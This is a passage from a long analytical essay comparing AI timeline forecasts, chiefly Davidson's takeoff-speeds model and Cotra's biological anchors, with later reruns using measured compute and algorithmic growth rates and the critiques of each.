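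The evidence for the size of the gap is weak and points in different directions. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times bigger than GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more increases of that size would separate 20% automation from 100% automation, or about five orders of magnitude. Brain size suggests a smaller gap. Extrapolating the weak correlation between brain volume and IQ far beyond the data suggests that a tenfold larger brain would add more than 100 IQ points, enough to cross the gap with one or two orders of magnitude more training. But brain comparisons don't account for AI being much better at some tasks than at others. Davidson considered anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

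If the requirement for full automation stays the same, a wider gap brings full automation sooner, because useful AI arrives earlier and has more time to help with the remaining work. With a gap close to zero, AI would give almost no help before full automation, and the model would behave much as if it had no feedback.

### How research turns into better software

To let AI speed up research, the model needs a rule for how much progress a given amount of research produces. Davidson took his from the economics of growth. In a simple form:

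software growth rate = k × (research input)^λ × (software level)^−β

The software level measures how efficient algorithms are. At level 2, one FLOP does the work that two did in 2020. The constant k only sets the scale. The exponent λ accounts for researchers getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the research input only doubles the growth rate. The exponent β makes progress harder as it accumulates, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

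The full *Takeoff speeds report* describes the same relation in terms of cumulative effort, with software doubling 1.25 times each time the total research done so far doubles. If researchers don't get in each other's way (λ = 1), this corresponds to β = 0.8. Each doubling of software then takes about 1.74 times as much research as the last, so the same research staff improves it only 57% as fast after each doubling. If research input grows at 25% a year, software growth settles at 25 ÷ 0.8, or about 31% a year. If the input stopped growing, software growth would gradually fall toward zero.

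Davidson chose the figure of 1.25 partly by judgement. Between 2012 and 2020, the computation needed to match an early image-recognition system halved every 16 months, while Davidson estimated that research input in computer vision grew by about 20% a year. Those numbers imply 2.5 software doublings for each doubling of research input. Davidson halved this to 1.25, following Cotra, who had argued that researchers get quicker feedback on an image benchmark than on a kind of system that nobody has built. Using 2.5 would bring the AGI date forward by about three years. Another forecaster recommended using 2.5, arguing that it was closer to the evidence.

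Davidson treated chips the same way, but with much higher returns to research. Data on graphics processors from 2006 to 2022 suggest that each doubling of cumulative research doubles computation per dollar about 5.2 times, so each doubling of computation per dollar takes about 14% more research than the one before. The model lowers the 5.2 as chips approach physical limits.

### AI joins the research staff

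So far all the research input comes from people. Davidson then lets AI supply a growing share of it. In the simplest version, if AI performs a fraction f of research tasks:

research input = (human researchers)^(1−f) × (effective compute running research AIs)^f

The share of research tasks done by AI, f, runs from 0, when people do everything, to 1, when AI does. In between, the growth of research input is a weighted average of the growth of the human and AI workforces. If effective compute grows at 100% a year, Davidson's ballpark figure, and human input grows at 25%, then AI adds about 25 percentage points to the growth of research input once it does a quarter of the tasks. That matches the growth rate of human input, and above that share AI contributes more than hiring.

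Better software then feeds back in two ways. It increases the effective compute of the next training run, which lets AI take over more tasks. It also lets developers run more copies of AI on the tasks it has already taken over. Better chips have both effects too, but more slowly, because factories have to make them before anyone can use them.

The full model adds bottlenecks, which address the objection a commenter made to Cotra in 2022. If AI automates half of all research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. Unlimited AI labour on the automated half raises output further, until the remaining human tasks limit it. With Davidson's central guess for the strength of this effect, the total gain is between twofold and eightfold. For 20% automation, it is between 1.25-fold and about twofold. Davidson also reserved a fixed share of software research for the physical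 computation used in experiments, and a share of chip research for laboratory equipment. AI labour cannot replace either.

If AI did all the research and nothing else limited progress, the research input would be proportional to the software level, and software would grow at a rate proportional to (software level)^(λ−β). Growth accelerates when λ is greater than β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last, so if the first took a month, infinitely many doublings would take about eight months in total. Davidson expected returns to worsen long before that. This explosion hardly affects a timeline median, because most of it happens after the milestone. The median moves because AI helps with some of the research before then.

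### When the world wakes up

Davidson also added a jump in investment, assuming that governments and companies would "wake up" to AI's value once it could readily automate about 6% of tasks. From then on, the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap, and worldwide spending on chips doubles about every three years. Spending on chip research grows 17% a year instead of about 5%, and spending on software research grows 25% instead of 20%.

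He chose these rates by looking at cases where a country or industry expanded as fast as it could. Munitions output in the Second World War grew 20% to 45% a year in most of the countries he examined, and American space research grew from a small base at 36% a year between 1954 and 1966. He called the resulting numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

Even with no help from AI, these assumptions produce faster growth than Cotra's. The rates in the table are continuously compounded, so they can be added.

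| | Cotra's method | Davidson, after the wake-up, without AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 28% a year, then 3% at the ceiling | About 97% a year, then about 22% |
| Computation per dollar | 28% | About 25%, rising towards 88% over more than ten years |
| Algorithms | About 28% | About 31% |
| Total, in orders of magnitude a year | 0.36, then 0.26 | About 0.7, then about 0.4 |

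The wake-up is a structural change, and the different long-run rates for spending are parameter changes. The model's median year for the wake-up was about 2036. In June 2023 a reviewer on Astral Codex Ten, who took the median to be 2034, thought that was far too conservative and wondered whether the wake-up had already happened.

### The dates Davidson published

Davidson published several dates for the year in which AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks, and they depend mostly on the training requirement.

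| Run | Training requirement in FLOP | Davidson's model | Cotra's method, as Davidson reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run, easier AGI | 10^33 | 2038 | 2043 |
| Single run, best guess | 10^36 | 2044 | 2050 |
| Single run, harder AGI | 10^39 | 2050 | 2062 |
| Median of 10,000 runs | Median about 10^36 | 2043 | 2053 |
| Median with a lower range of requirements | Median about 10^31 | 2034 | Not given |

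The distribution around the 2043 median was very wide, with a 10% chance of full automation by 2030, an 80% chance by 2070, and an 11% chance that it does not happen before 2100. Lowering the requirement by five orders of magnitude moved the median by almost ten years, so a forecaster who accepted the model's treatment of feedback could still move the median as far as feedback does by changing that one uncertain input.

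The model's median year depends little on which of its milestones you choose. In the main set of runs, the medians for automating all research on software and chips, for training AGI, and for being able to automate everything else all fall between late 2042 and early 2043, because progress is so fast by then.

Some accounts give 2040 instead, including one critic's summary that the model predicts 20% automation by 2036 and full automation by 2040. They probably use the version of the model in which AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer. This option shortens Davidson's best-guess timeline by about five years, from 2044 to about 2039. OpenAI had found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. In Davidson's model, there would be enough computation to run trillions of AGIs by the time anyone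 trained the first one, so longer thinking could replace a good deal of training.

All of these dates are model outputs for when AI could do the work, and they exclude delays before anyone puts it to use. Davidson used his judgement to adjust his forecast of how long the last stretch takes, but his summary gives no adjusted median for the date.

### How much of the gap comes from feedback

Davidson estimated that his dates are about six years earlier than Cotra's because AI systems speed up research and economic growth before AGI arrives, and about two years earlier because the share of world output spent on a training run grows faster. Other features of the model push the date later, so the two figures need not add up to the total difference. The six years include the effect of AI making the economy richer, which pays for more chips. This effect is probably smaller than the effect on research,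 because he estimates that AI becomes important to the economy only when it can automate about 45% of tasks, compared with 25% for research.

Davidson also published a comparison without AI labour, though only for the stretch from 20% to 100% automation. In the best-guess run, this stretch takes about 12 years with human investment alone and about five when AI labour is included. That run reaches full automation in 2044, so it reaches 20% in about 2039, and without AI labour it would reach full automation in about 2051. Cotra's method gives 2050 for the same requirement. So in this run feedback explains roughly the whole difference between the two models, and the effects of faster investment and extra bottlenecks approximately cancel out.

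The calculation is rough. AI labour also helps a little before the 20% mark, so the date without it should be somewhat later still. Davidson's summary gives no median from the 10,000 runs with feedback switched off, so it doesn't show directly how much of the ten years is due to feedback. Six or seven years is a reasonable estimate, and the rest comes from faster spending and from sampling many combinations of parameters.

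Davidson's choice of milestone makes his date later. Cotra was forecasting TAI, and Davidson thought automating every cognitive task was harder, so he raised her training requirement by one order of magnitude. He noted that this makes the true shift bigger than his table of single runs suggests. In that table, changing the requirement by three orders of magnitude moves his date by six years, so one order moves it by about two. For an event as easy as Cotra's, his best-guess run would give about 2042, a shift of about eight years.

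The effect of feedback also depends on the size of the gap, and Davidson warned that the shifts in his table were very sensitive to it. The table uses a wider gap where AGI is harder, three orders of magnitude for the first row and six for the third, and the difference from Cotra's date grows accordingly from five years to eight. The *Astral Codex Ten* reviewer tried to remove the acceleration by changing settings in the online version of the model. Making researchers get in each other's way much more removed it, as did the ready-made "conservative" settings, but most single changes moved the date without changing the shape of the curve. Some acceleration in the model is therefore a more robust result than any particular date.

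Davidson's 2043 date and Cotra's 2022 median of about 2040 can be compared only through the 2020 version of Cotra's model. Davidson's date rests on that version's higher requirement for TAI, while Cotra's 2022 median reflects a lower bar and her other changes. Compared directly, the two dates seem to show that adding feedback makes AI arrive later. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that adding an accelerator to the old model can only bring its date forward, so one of the two forecasts needed updating.

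### What critics said

Davidson's report is hundreds of pages long and his model has dozens of parameters, and much of the published criticism concerns what that complexity hides. One critic read the code and found that, because of how the model links its thresholds, raising the compute required for full automation can lower the compute required to automate the easiest tasks. If full automation requires 10^39 FLOP instead of 10^36, while 20% automation still requires 10^32, the threshold for automating 5% of tasks falls from about 10^30.6 to 10^29.5, even though nothing about the easy tasks has changed. The wake-up and the surge in investment that comes with it then happen about two and a half years sooner.

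The critic rewrote the code so that the early thresholds no longer depended on the late ones. Under the same change of view, early automation stayed where it was, and the stretch from 20% to 100% took 11 years instead of 8.6. Davidson, who commented on the critique before publication, suggested as a reason for the original pattern that if tasks bunch together above the 20% mark, they probably bunch together below it as well. That is a fair default, but it is an empirical assumption that readers who disagree cannot change through the published parameters.

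The same critic disputed one of Davidson's main conclusions, that a slower final stretch means earlier AGI if the training requirement is the same. This holds in the model, where one can widen the gap without changing anything else, but in reality whatever makes the last tasks slow to automate might also make it harder for AI to substitute for people in research. When the critic widened the gap to seven orders of magnitude, strengthened the research bottleneck and removed the option of longer thinking time, full automation came later than in Davidson's best guess. The argument seems logically sound to me. It also weakens the six-year figure, which likewise assumes that the gap and the bottlenecks vary separately.

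The model also includes only the tasks that people did in 2020. If automation creates new kinds of work that AI is bad at, then automating everything on the 2020 list is not full automation. Davidson responded by including the new tasks in the training requirement and strengthening the bottleneck. The critic replied that the requirement would then depend on when AGI arrives, which the model is supposed to predict, because a later date leaves time for more new tasks to appear.

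Kannegieter studied the report, presented Davidson with five arguments for later medians, and published them with Davidson's encouragement. Davidson also listed reasons for delay that the equations omit, including the time needed to gather training data, deploy new systems in research, and reassign researchers from tasks that AI has taken over. He thought these delays would make the final stretch about 30% longer.

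The reviewer on *Astral Codex Ten* worried that a forecaster with dozens of uncertain parameters will reconsider them if the result looks absurd and leave them alone if it looks sensible, so the model can end up agreeing with what informed people already believe. In 2023, informed people expected human-level AI in the 2030s or early 2040s, and the model gave 2043. The reviewer did not accuse Davidson of rigging the model, but trusted its forecast of a three-year final stretch more than the 2043 date, because there was no prevailing opinion about the final stretch for the model to match.

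### GATE and the choice to invest

Davidson described his treatment of investment as "hacky". Spending follows one path before the wake-up and another after it, and nobody in the model decides whether it is worthwhile. Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model makes investment a choice that weighs consumption today against output later, with a cost for expanding too quickly. Automation raises output, part of the extra output pays for more computation and research, and these allow more automation. The feedback in GATE therefore works through the whole economy's budget, whereas in Davidson's model AI also does research directly.

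According to later accounts, GATE's date is 2034 when the model is run with median parameters. The closest comparison from Davidson's model is 2044, which also comes from a single run, using his best guesses. The ten-year gap does not measure the effect of modeling investment better, because the two models also differ in their other inputs. Isolating that effect would require running both models with the same training requirement and the same starting growth rates.

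## Putting measured growth rates into the older models, 2025 and 2026

Anyone can change an input in the public version of Davidson's model and see how far the date moves. In 2025 a forecaster used it to update two inputs that newer evidence had made outdated. Epoch AI had measured effective compute growing about 12x a year, while the model assumed about 2.5x. The best AI systems of late 2024 also seemed able to do a few percent of the work of AI research, which suggested that full automation would take far less training than Davidson had supposed. The forecaster ran the model with each change alone and then with both.

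| Inputs changed | Initial growth of effective compute | Training requirement in FLOP | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5x a year | 10^36 | About 2040 |
| Growth only | 12x a year | 10^36 | Late 2034 |
| Requirement only | 2.5x a year | About 2 × 10^32 | 2032 |
| Both | 12x a year | About 2 × 10^32 | Late 2028 |

The 2040 baseline comes from the public version's default settings, so these dates are comparable with each other but not with the 2043 median of Davidson's 10,000 runs.

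### Five years and eight years make eleven

Faster growth alone brings full automation forward by about five years, and the lower requirement alone by about eight. The run with both changes brings it forward by eleven years. Adding the separate effects would give thirteen years and a date of 2027.

The savings overlap because each change reduces what the other saves. Cutting the requirement removes 3.7 orders of magnitude, which would have taken less time to cover with fast growth, so the cut saves eight years when growth is slow and six when it is fast. Faster growth saves five years with the original requirement and three with the reduced one.

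The forecaster credited the growth data with about half of the eleven-year change. That is right if the growth rate changes first, since it then accounts for five of the years. If the requirement changes first, the growth data account for three, or about a quarter. The evidence doesn't favour either order. Averaging the two orders gives growth four years and the requirement seven, but averaging is only a convention. Only the eleven-year total doesn't depend on such a choice.

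### Fitting the growth data into the equations

The forecaster described AI's inputs as growing five times faster than the model had estimated, comparing a yearly multiple of 12 with the model's 2.5. But the time needed to reach a given level depends on orders of magnitude per year, which are 1.08 and 0.40, so for a timeline, growth was about 2.7 times as fast.

Even so, simple division gives a bigger saving than five years. The forecaster put the systems of late 2024 at about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, nine orders of magnitude short of Davidson's requirement. Closing that gap takes about 23 years at the old rate and about eight years at the new one, a saving of more than 14 years. Davidson's model gives a much smaller saving for two reasons. Its research feedback and investment surge already shorten the slow case, which ends in 2040 instead of the 2047 that division gives. It also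 caps the share of the world's AI chips that a single training run can use at 10%. With the default settings, the share grows about 55% a year from 2022 and reaches the cap in about 2029. At the 150% a year that the forecaster entered, it should reach the cap in about 2025, after which physical computation grows much more slowly. The run set to grow 12x a year therefore grows that fast only in its first few years.

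Algorithms needed different treatment because the model has no input for how fast they improve. It takes the growth of research staff and research computation, and a figure for the returns to that research. The forecaster kept Davidson's returns of 1.25 and calculated that research inputs would have to grow 2.4x a year for algorithms to become 3x as efficient each year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. Davidson had assumed that research inputs would grow roughly 20% a year.

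The 2.4x annual growth in research inputs is an unmeasured value, set so that the equations, with returns of 1.25, reproduce the measured result. Other pairs of input growth and returns fit equally well. With returns of 2.5, which another forecaster had recommended to Davidson, inputs need to grow only 55% a year. Both versions match the past, but their forecasts differ because higher returns make AI's own contribution to research more powerful. By keeping returns at 1.25, the forecaster chose weaker feedback and so probably a later date.

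Changing only the parameters also came close to removing the wake-up from Davidson's model. The wake-up raises growth rates once AI becomes valuable enough. In the rerun, the share of chips going to the largest training run and the inputs to software research each grow as fast after the wake-up as before it. The wake-up still raises spending on chip manufacturing and speeds up part of chip research, but it no longer has much effect on the date. The new values reflect a belief that much of the investment surge Davidson expected in about 2036 had already begun.

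### What AI could already do in 2024

Davidson's curve goes from no automation to 5% of tasks with only a fourfold increase in compute. He put the 5% mark at about 10^30.6 FLOP, so automation begins at about 10^30. Systems trained with 10^27 FLOP should therefore have automated nothing.

In November 2024 METR published RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks on which the best models scored as well as human researchers who had about four hours. The forecaster guessed that such models could automate between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks and took 2.5% as a central value. Davidson weights tasks by what people earn from them, so 1% means only that a researcher paid $500,000 a year would find AI's help with core tasks worth about $5,000 a year. By Davidson's estimates, going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more FLOP. Counting up from 10^27 gives a requirement of about 5 ×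 10^32 FLOP if the current share is 1% and 2 × 10^32 if it is 2.5%.

The milestone stays the same, so this is a parameter change, but the inference depends on the forecaster's choices to hold the gap fixed and lower the requirement. If the requirement stayed at 10^36 and the gap were instead widened to about nine orders of magnitude, the same observation would be almost no evidence about the date of full automation. The forecaster's conservative scenario falls between these, with a gap of eight orders and a requirement of 10^35.

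Another problem is that the observation concerns AI research while the requirement concerns the whole economy. In Davidson's model, AI that can do 20% of AI research tasks can do 6% of all tasks. An AI that does 2.5% of research would then do less than 2.5% of the economy's work, so the requirement for automating everything should be somewhat higher.

The two changes also aren't independent, because the lower requirement was calculated using the faster growth rate. The estimate of 10^27 starts from the physical computation used to train a large open model, about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and adjusts it for algorithmic progress of 3x a year since 2022. At 1.3x a year, which is closer to Davidson's assumption, the model's effective compute would be about eight times lower, and so would the requirement inferred from it. The run with the old growth rate and the new requirement is therefore inconsistent.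 A consistent run would use a lower requirement and give a date somewhat before 2032.

### A headline from a spreadsheet

The forecaster's headline date of 2030 is the mean of three scenarios, and none of the four runs gives that date. The central scenario reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028, the aggressive one in 2026 and the conservative one in 2035. The forecaster used a spreadsheet for these scenarios because the public model isn't suited to fine adjustments.

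Moving to a spreadsheet changed the model's structure. The spreadsheet has no feedback from AI to research or to the economy until the last year or so, when the forecaster adds the acceleration by hand. It also includes a slowdown that the four runs did not. Training compute grows 4x a year at first, 3x by 2027 and 2.5x by 2030, because a company that kept up the earlier pace would approach $1 trillion in data centre costs soon after 2030. Algorithmic progress slows at half that rate.

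The milestone also shifted a little. The scenarios track the share of AI research that AI can do, which in Davidson's model runs one to two years ahead of the share for the rest of the economy. This makes the date too early, but leaving out early research feedback makes it too late. The forecaster expected the two errors to partly cancel.

A narrower gap has opposite effects in the two versions. In Davidson's model, it delays full automation because it leaves less time for feedback. In the spreadsheet, it brings full automation forward. There the forecaster holds fixed what AI can do today, so a narrower gap means a lower requirement, and there is no early feedback to lose. The aggressive scenario uses a narrow gap of 4.5 orders of magnitude to reach 2026. Whether a smaller gap means shorter timelines therefore depends on which quantity the forecaster holds fixed.

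Feedback from AI speeding up AI research matters much less here than it did in 2023. The forecaster estimated that it brings the central date forward by one to two years, compared with about six in Davidson's estimate. In this model, ordinary scaling covers most of the distance in three or four years, which leaves AI little time to speed up research. In the central scenario, the overall pace hardly changes until 2028, when AI does more than 80% of the research.

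So the late-2028 date comes from changing a parameter in Davidson's model, subject to the choices above. The 2030 date also reflects a different model structure, a slightly different milestone and the forecaster's judgement about how far spending can go. On spending, the central scenario had companies training their 2027 models in data centres costing about $10 billion, but the forecaster soon agreed that the real ones would very likely cost more. The scenario might still hold, because a single training run may use only about 5% of a company's computing budget.

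### Alexander's one bad number

In February 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used the same growth data to explain why Cotra's 2020 median was so late. He thought her premises had held up well, including her forecast of how much companies would spend on computation. Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which she and Davidson estimated at about 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Overall, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, while Epoch's figures gave 10.7x.

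In his account, 3.6x is both the old forecasts' total growth rate, including algorithmic progress, and Epoch's measured growth rate for physical computation alone. Algorithmic progress of 3x a year raises Epoch's figure to about 10.7x a year.

GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and Alexander describes the gap between that and AGI as twelve orders of magnitude. The table divides that gap by his growth rates and by those in the 2025 rerun.

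| Growth of effective compute | What the figure describes | Years for 12 orders | Arrival, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x a year | Davidson's assumptions, according to the rerun | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6x a year | Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions, according to Astral Codex Ten | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7x a year | Epoch's data, according to Astral Codex Ten | 12 | 2032 |
| 12x a year | Epoch's data, according to the rerun | 11 | 2031 |

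The two measured rates agree for practical purposes, since over twelve orders of magnitude they differ by about half a year. The rerun used 4x to 5x a year for physical computation, where Alexander used 3.6x. Epoch's figures are compatible with both. Its headline rate for physical computation was 4.6x, but its spending growth of 2.6x and hardware improvement of 1.35x multiply to 3.5x.

The assumed growth rates give dates more than eight years apart, and 3.6x a year doesn't reproduce the forecast it is meant to explain. At that rate, twelve orders of magnitude take 22 years, which gives 2042, while Cotra's median was about 2050. Her projections imply slower average growth. She expected a developer in 2050 to be able to afford the equivalent of roughly 4 × 10^35 FLOP at 2020 efficiency. Getting there from 10^23 in 30 years means growing by an average of about 2.6x a year, close to the rerun's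 2.5x, and at that rate twelve orders take until about 2049. Growth in her model started faster and slowed as spending approached its ceiling, so 3.6x can at most describe the early years.

Her median was also later than the distance alone implies because the weights on her anchors add up to 90%, which left a 10% chance that none of them would be enough. For the overall probability to reach 50%, the probability in the remaining 90% of cases had to reach about 56%, which happens later than the median for those cases.

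### How much algorithms explain

Alexander's figures support his view that the main error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress. If the old forecasts had algorithms improving 30% a year, they had physical computation growing about 2.8x a year. Correcting algorithms alone cuts his 22 years to 13, and correcting physical computation alone cuts them to 18. Correcting both gives 12, so the savings overlap again. Algorithms account for between six and nine of the ten years saved, depending on which correction is made first.

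Alexander's summary of the 2025 rerun in Astral Codex Ten is wrong to say that putting Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030. Epoch's growth rates alone gave late 2034. To get an earlier date, the forecaster also had to lower the training requirement by a factor of 5,000. The 2030 figure is the average from the spreadsheet.

The omission weakens Alexander's larger argument, which was that Cotra's biological anchors landed in about the right place and that correcting two growth parameters would have made her forecast look prescient six years later. Davidson's requirement was one order of magnitude above Cotra's, so if the rerun is right, hers was still hundreds of times too high. By present opinion, late 2034 is still a much better forecast than 2040, so Alexander was right that growth rates were one large error, but the requirement may have been another of similar size.

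He also understated the effect of Cotra's effective horizons when he said in the same retrospective that the differences between them don't register much on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. Her one-second horizon and her horizon of nearly three hours are four orders of magnitude apart, a third of that scale. Covering that gap takes about seven years at 3.6x growth a year and about four at 10.7x.

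Cotra had warned readers about her estimate of algorithmic progress, which later proved wrong. She wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this than on any other main component. Her chief source was the image-recognition study behind Davidson's figure, which found that matching AlexNet, the breakthrough network of 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019. The study's figures implied that the computation needed halved every 16 months. Cotra started from that halving time and lengthened it because she doubted that progress towards a transformative model would be as fast.

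Her caution explains less than half of the error. A halving every 16 months is an improvement of about 1.7x a year. Using 1.7x instead of 1.3x, with Alexander's other numbers, shortens the wait from 22 years to 18. The remaining five years or so come from the study itself, because matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found the big improvements. A reader asked Alexander whether progress on the harder task of improving the best AI would slow in the same way. He wasn't sure, but he thought that making AI of a given level cheaper should bring diminishing returns, while improving the best AI might not.

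David Schneider-Joseph, who had also advised on the 2025 rerun, pointed out in a comment that the same study reported much shorter halving times for other tasks, from 25 days to six months. Epoch later measured progress of 3x a year, which is a halving every seven and a half months, so Cotra's own source contained faster rates than Epoch's.

Alexander reposted another part of that comment in *Open Thread 422* and asked whether everyone had missed it. Cotra had estimated that machine learning in 2020 was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain. She based this on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, which would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. If the date is wrong by 20 years, the estimate is off by 2.4 orders of magnitude at the slow rate of algorithmic progress she assumed, and by 9.5 if algorithms improve 3x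 a year. Correcting her growth rate but keeping her starting point is therefore riskier than it looks, because faster progress makes an error in the starting date matter more.

### Other explanations for the late median

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had criticised Cotra's report with two more years of data than she had. He correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than the report assumed. He also objected that the model used fixed values instead of distributions for the rate of algorithmic progress and the price trend of computation. Astral Codex Ten suggests that using distributions might have led to a formal sensitivity analysis, which would have shown how much the forecast depended on these terms.

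That criticism explains the model's overconfidence better than its late median. Suppose Cotra had still centred the forecast on the wrong growth rate, 3.6x a year, but considered 2x and 10.7x equally likely. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude would take 40 years at 2x, 22 at 3.6x and 12 at 10.7x. The median would still be 22 years, but the forecast would have given a one-third chance of arrival by 2032. Cotra's actual model gave less than a 10% chance of arrival by today's median date.

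The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist thought the report's apparent complexity hid an assumption that hardware would keep improving. If computation gets cheaper indefinitely, it eventually becomes cheap enough to meet any requirement. Almost as an aside, he added that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers. Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist was wrong in his main criticism but right in the aside. Hardware prices fell roughly as Cotra expected, while the thinly supported algorithmic forecast turned out to matter most. The two explanations are compatible, because when a forecast depends on a few guesses, the worst guess will make it fail.

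Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, rejected the method itself. He argued that the first AGI would come from some technique nobody could yet describe, and that Cotra's parameters might not even be properties of such a system. He doubted that scaling up the existing architecture would get much past the level he expected of GPT-4. He also noted that her median was 30 years away, the distance at which forecasters are said to place strong AI no matter when they make the forecast.

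Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the report was meant to bound timelines. Cotra had estimated when one expensive route to transformative AI would become affordable. Somebody might find a cheaper route before then, so the date works as a soft upper limit even if AI arrives in some other way. Karnofsky used the report as one input to his own judgement. His median was about 2060, ten years later than the report's, and he knew several people who had used the same analysis to reach medians of 15 years or less. He thought a trend line through past forecasts would not match the 30-year pattern closely and would have predicted a later date than Cotra's.

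Karnofsky's reply defends the framework better than the median. If 2050 is an upper bound, AI arriving in 2032 would not prove it wrong. But the passage he quotes from Cotra's report calls the probabilities "a rough central estimate", made after she had weighed the reasons for thinking them too late against reasons for delay. As a central estimate, 2050 would be 18 years off. His argument also doesn't answer Yudkowsky's deeper complaint, which is that nobody can bound a cost without knowing that the expensive route works at all. Karnofsky thought it probably would, given enough computation and decades of further innovation. By 2026 scaling had carried AI far beyond the point where Yudkowsky expected it to stall, which favours Karnofsky on this question.

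### Did the paradigm change?

Alexander argued that no new paradigm had made Cotra's calculation obsolete. He acknowledged one change in the trend, around 2024, when developers began letting models use much more computation while answering. He judged it too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude, and Cotra's model didn't measure that kind of computation.

A published rebuttal disputed this. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times the training computation of the last, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. AI kept improving partly because of computation at the time of use, the kind of change in how AI consumes resources that Yudkowsky had said would undo the estimate. Yudkowsky agreed, saying he had never required a change as big as the end of deep learning. He said a modest innovation within deep learning could break the calculation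 if it cut the required computation faster than the assumed halving every two to three years.

A reader of the rebuttal defended Cotra, arguing that extra computation at the time of use soon costs more than hiring a person, so developers can use it to gain a couple of years of progress but cannot keep scaling it as they scaled training. A one-off gain of this kind is like a correction to the starting point of Cotra's model. The model fails structurally if the gain keeps growing, because effective training compute is then no longer the right measure of the distance to transformative AI, and changing the growth rate cannot fix that.

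The rebuttal also criticized the anchors. Nematode worms account for more than 90% of the computation in the highest one, the evolution anchor. Alexander thought this was harmless because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, leaving an estimate close to what the most plausible anchor gives alone. The rebuttal replied that there is no reason to trust the middle of a range when the same method produced an absurd extreme. It compared Cotra's method to back-of-the-envelope estimation, where five guesses that are each off by a factor of two usually produce a result off by less than a factor of five. That works only when every guess is roughly right, and Cotra's lowest and highest anchors were about 17 orders of magnitude apart. Alexander couldn't say whether the averaging had worked as intended or by luck.

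### Numbers that fit an acceptable date

Some readers suspect that correcting the algorithmic figure in 2020 would not have changed Cotra's forecast. They think social pressure had more or less fixed the answer at a few decades, and that if one parameter had produced a shocking date, she would have adjusted another without meaning to deceive anyone. They point to her 2022 revision, which moved in the same direction as the opinions of people around her and which she attributed more to thinking and conversation than to events.

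Alexander replied that looking into the matter had made him believe this less. He said that Cotra had only one usable study of algorithmic progress, and that the median would have been far too late even if she had rounded the study's figure the other way. The arithmetic above confirms the second point, but the first is overstated, given the faster rates in the same study. The critics added that in 2022 Cotra found several ways to shorten the timeline without assuming faster algorithmic progress, so the model's forecast could evidently be changed in other ways.

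One commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, who had some inside view of Open Philanthropy, agreed that a median of about 30 years fairly summarized what people there believed around 2020, but recalled that only Cotra's report gave that figure. Another report the funder published, based on general prior probabilities, gave a much later date, and Davidson's gave a much earlier one. This spread suggests that the funder did not steer every report to an approved number. It is weak evidence about Cotra's report, though, because pressure can affect one person's choices without anyone coordinating it, and Davidson's date came out three years later, after opinion had moved. The published evidence cannot rule out that such pressure affected Cotra's report.

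### What "3x a year" measures

All these corrections rely on Epoch's estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, and several researchers have since questioned what it measures. Epoch acknowledged that it had few data points, combined different tests of ability, and could not separate better algorithms from better training data.

A more basic problem is the choice of baseline. MIT FutureTech, a research group on trends in computing, tested individual innovations and found that most brought small gains that were the same at any scale and together added up to less than a tenfold improvement. When the group extrapolated to the largest training runs, 91% of the total gain came from two others, the switch from an older architecture to the transformer and the Chinchilla study's rebalancing of model size and data. The advantage of these two grows with the amount of computation.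 Successive models can therefore show exponential progress against one reference algorithm and none against another.

If that is right, a better growth rate cannot fix a structural problem in the older models, which is that Cotra and Davidson multiply physical computation by algorithmic efficiency as if each could grow without the other. If most of the efficiency gain appears only when developers scale up, a slowdown in spending would slow both. AI researchers working on algorithms with a fixed supply of chips would also achieve less than Davidson assumes in his feedback loop. Chinchilla's effect on the forecast date depends on how it is counted. In Epoch's measure it counts as progress, which brings the date closer, but in Cotra's 2022 revision it raised the computation needed for a brain-sized model and pushed the date back.

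Measures of algorithmic progress can also miss some engineering work. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, as chips get faster and training runs spread over more of them, engineers have to work hard just to keep the same fraction of each chip busy. A year-to-year comparison would show more computation and no algorithmic progress, although the growth in computation required a great deal of invention. Alexander's conclusion that computation was forecast well and algorithms badly therefore partly reflects how the measurements classify that work.

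Another source of error is the choice of models that researchers compare. The usual method understates algorithmic progress if developers with the best algorithms also tend to use the most computation, because it attributes some of their algorithmic advantage to computation. It overstates progress if they tend to use less. In one economist's simple simulation, the error reached a factor of four in either direction, and a speculative calculation from experimental results suggested that Epoch's figure was too high.

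The 2025 rerun's conservative scenario allows for such doubts by assuming that algorithmic efficiency grows only 1.5x a year. Physical computation still grows 3.6x a year, so effective compute grows 5.4x, and twelve orders of magnitude take about 16 years from 2020 instead of 12. The date moves from 2032 to 2036, still 14 years before Cotra's median. Both dates assume that the physical compute used in training runs keeps growing at its recent pace into the 2030s. At that pace, the largest run would use about 3 × 10^29 FLOP by 2032, and the rerun's forecaster expected energy supply to become a serious constraint at about 10^29.

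## From the AI 2027 model to the AI Futures Model: a five-year delay itemised

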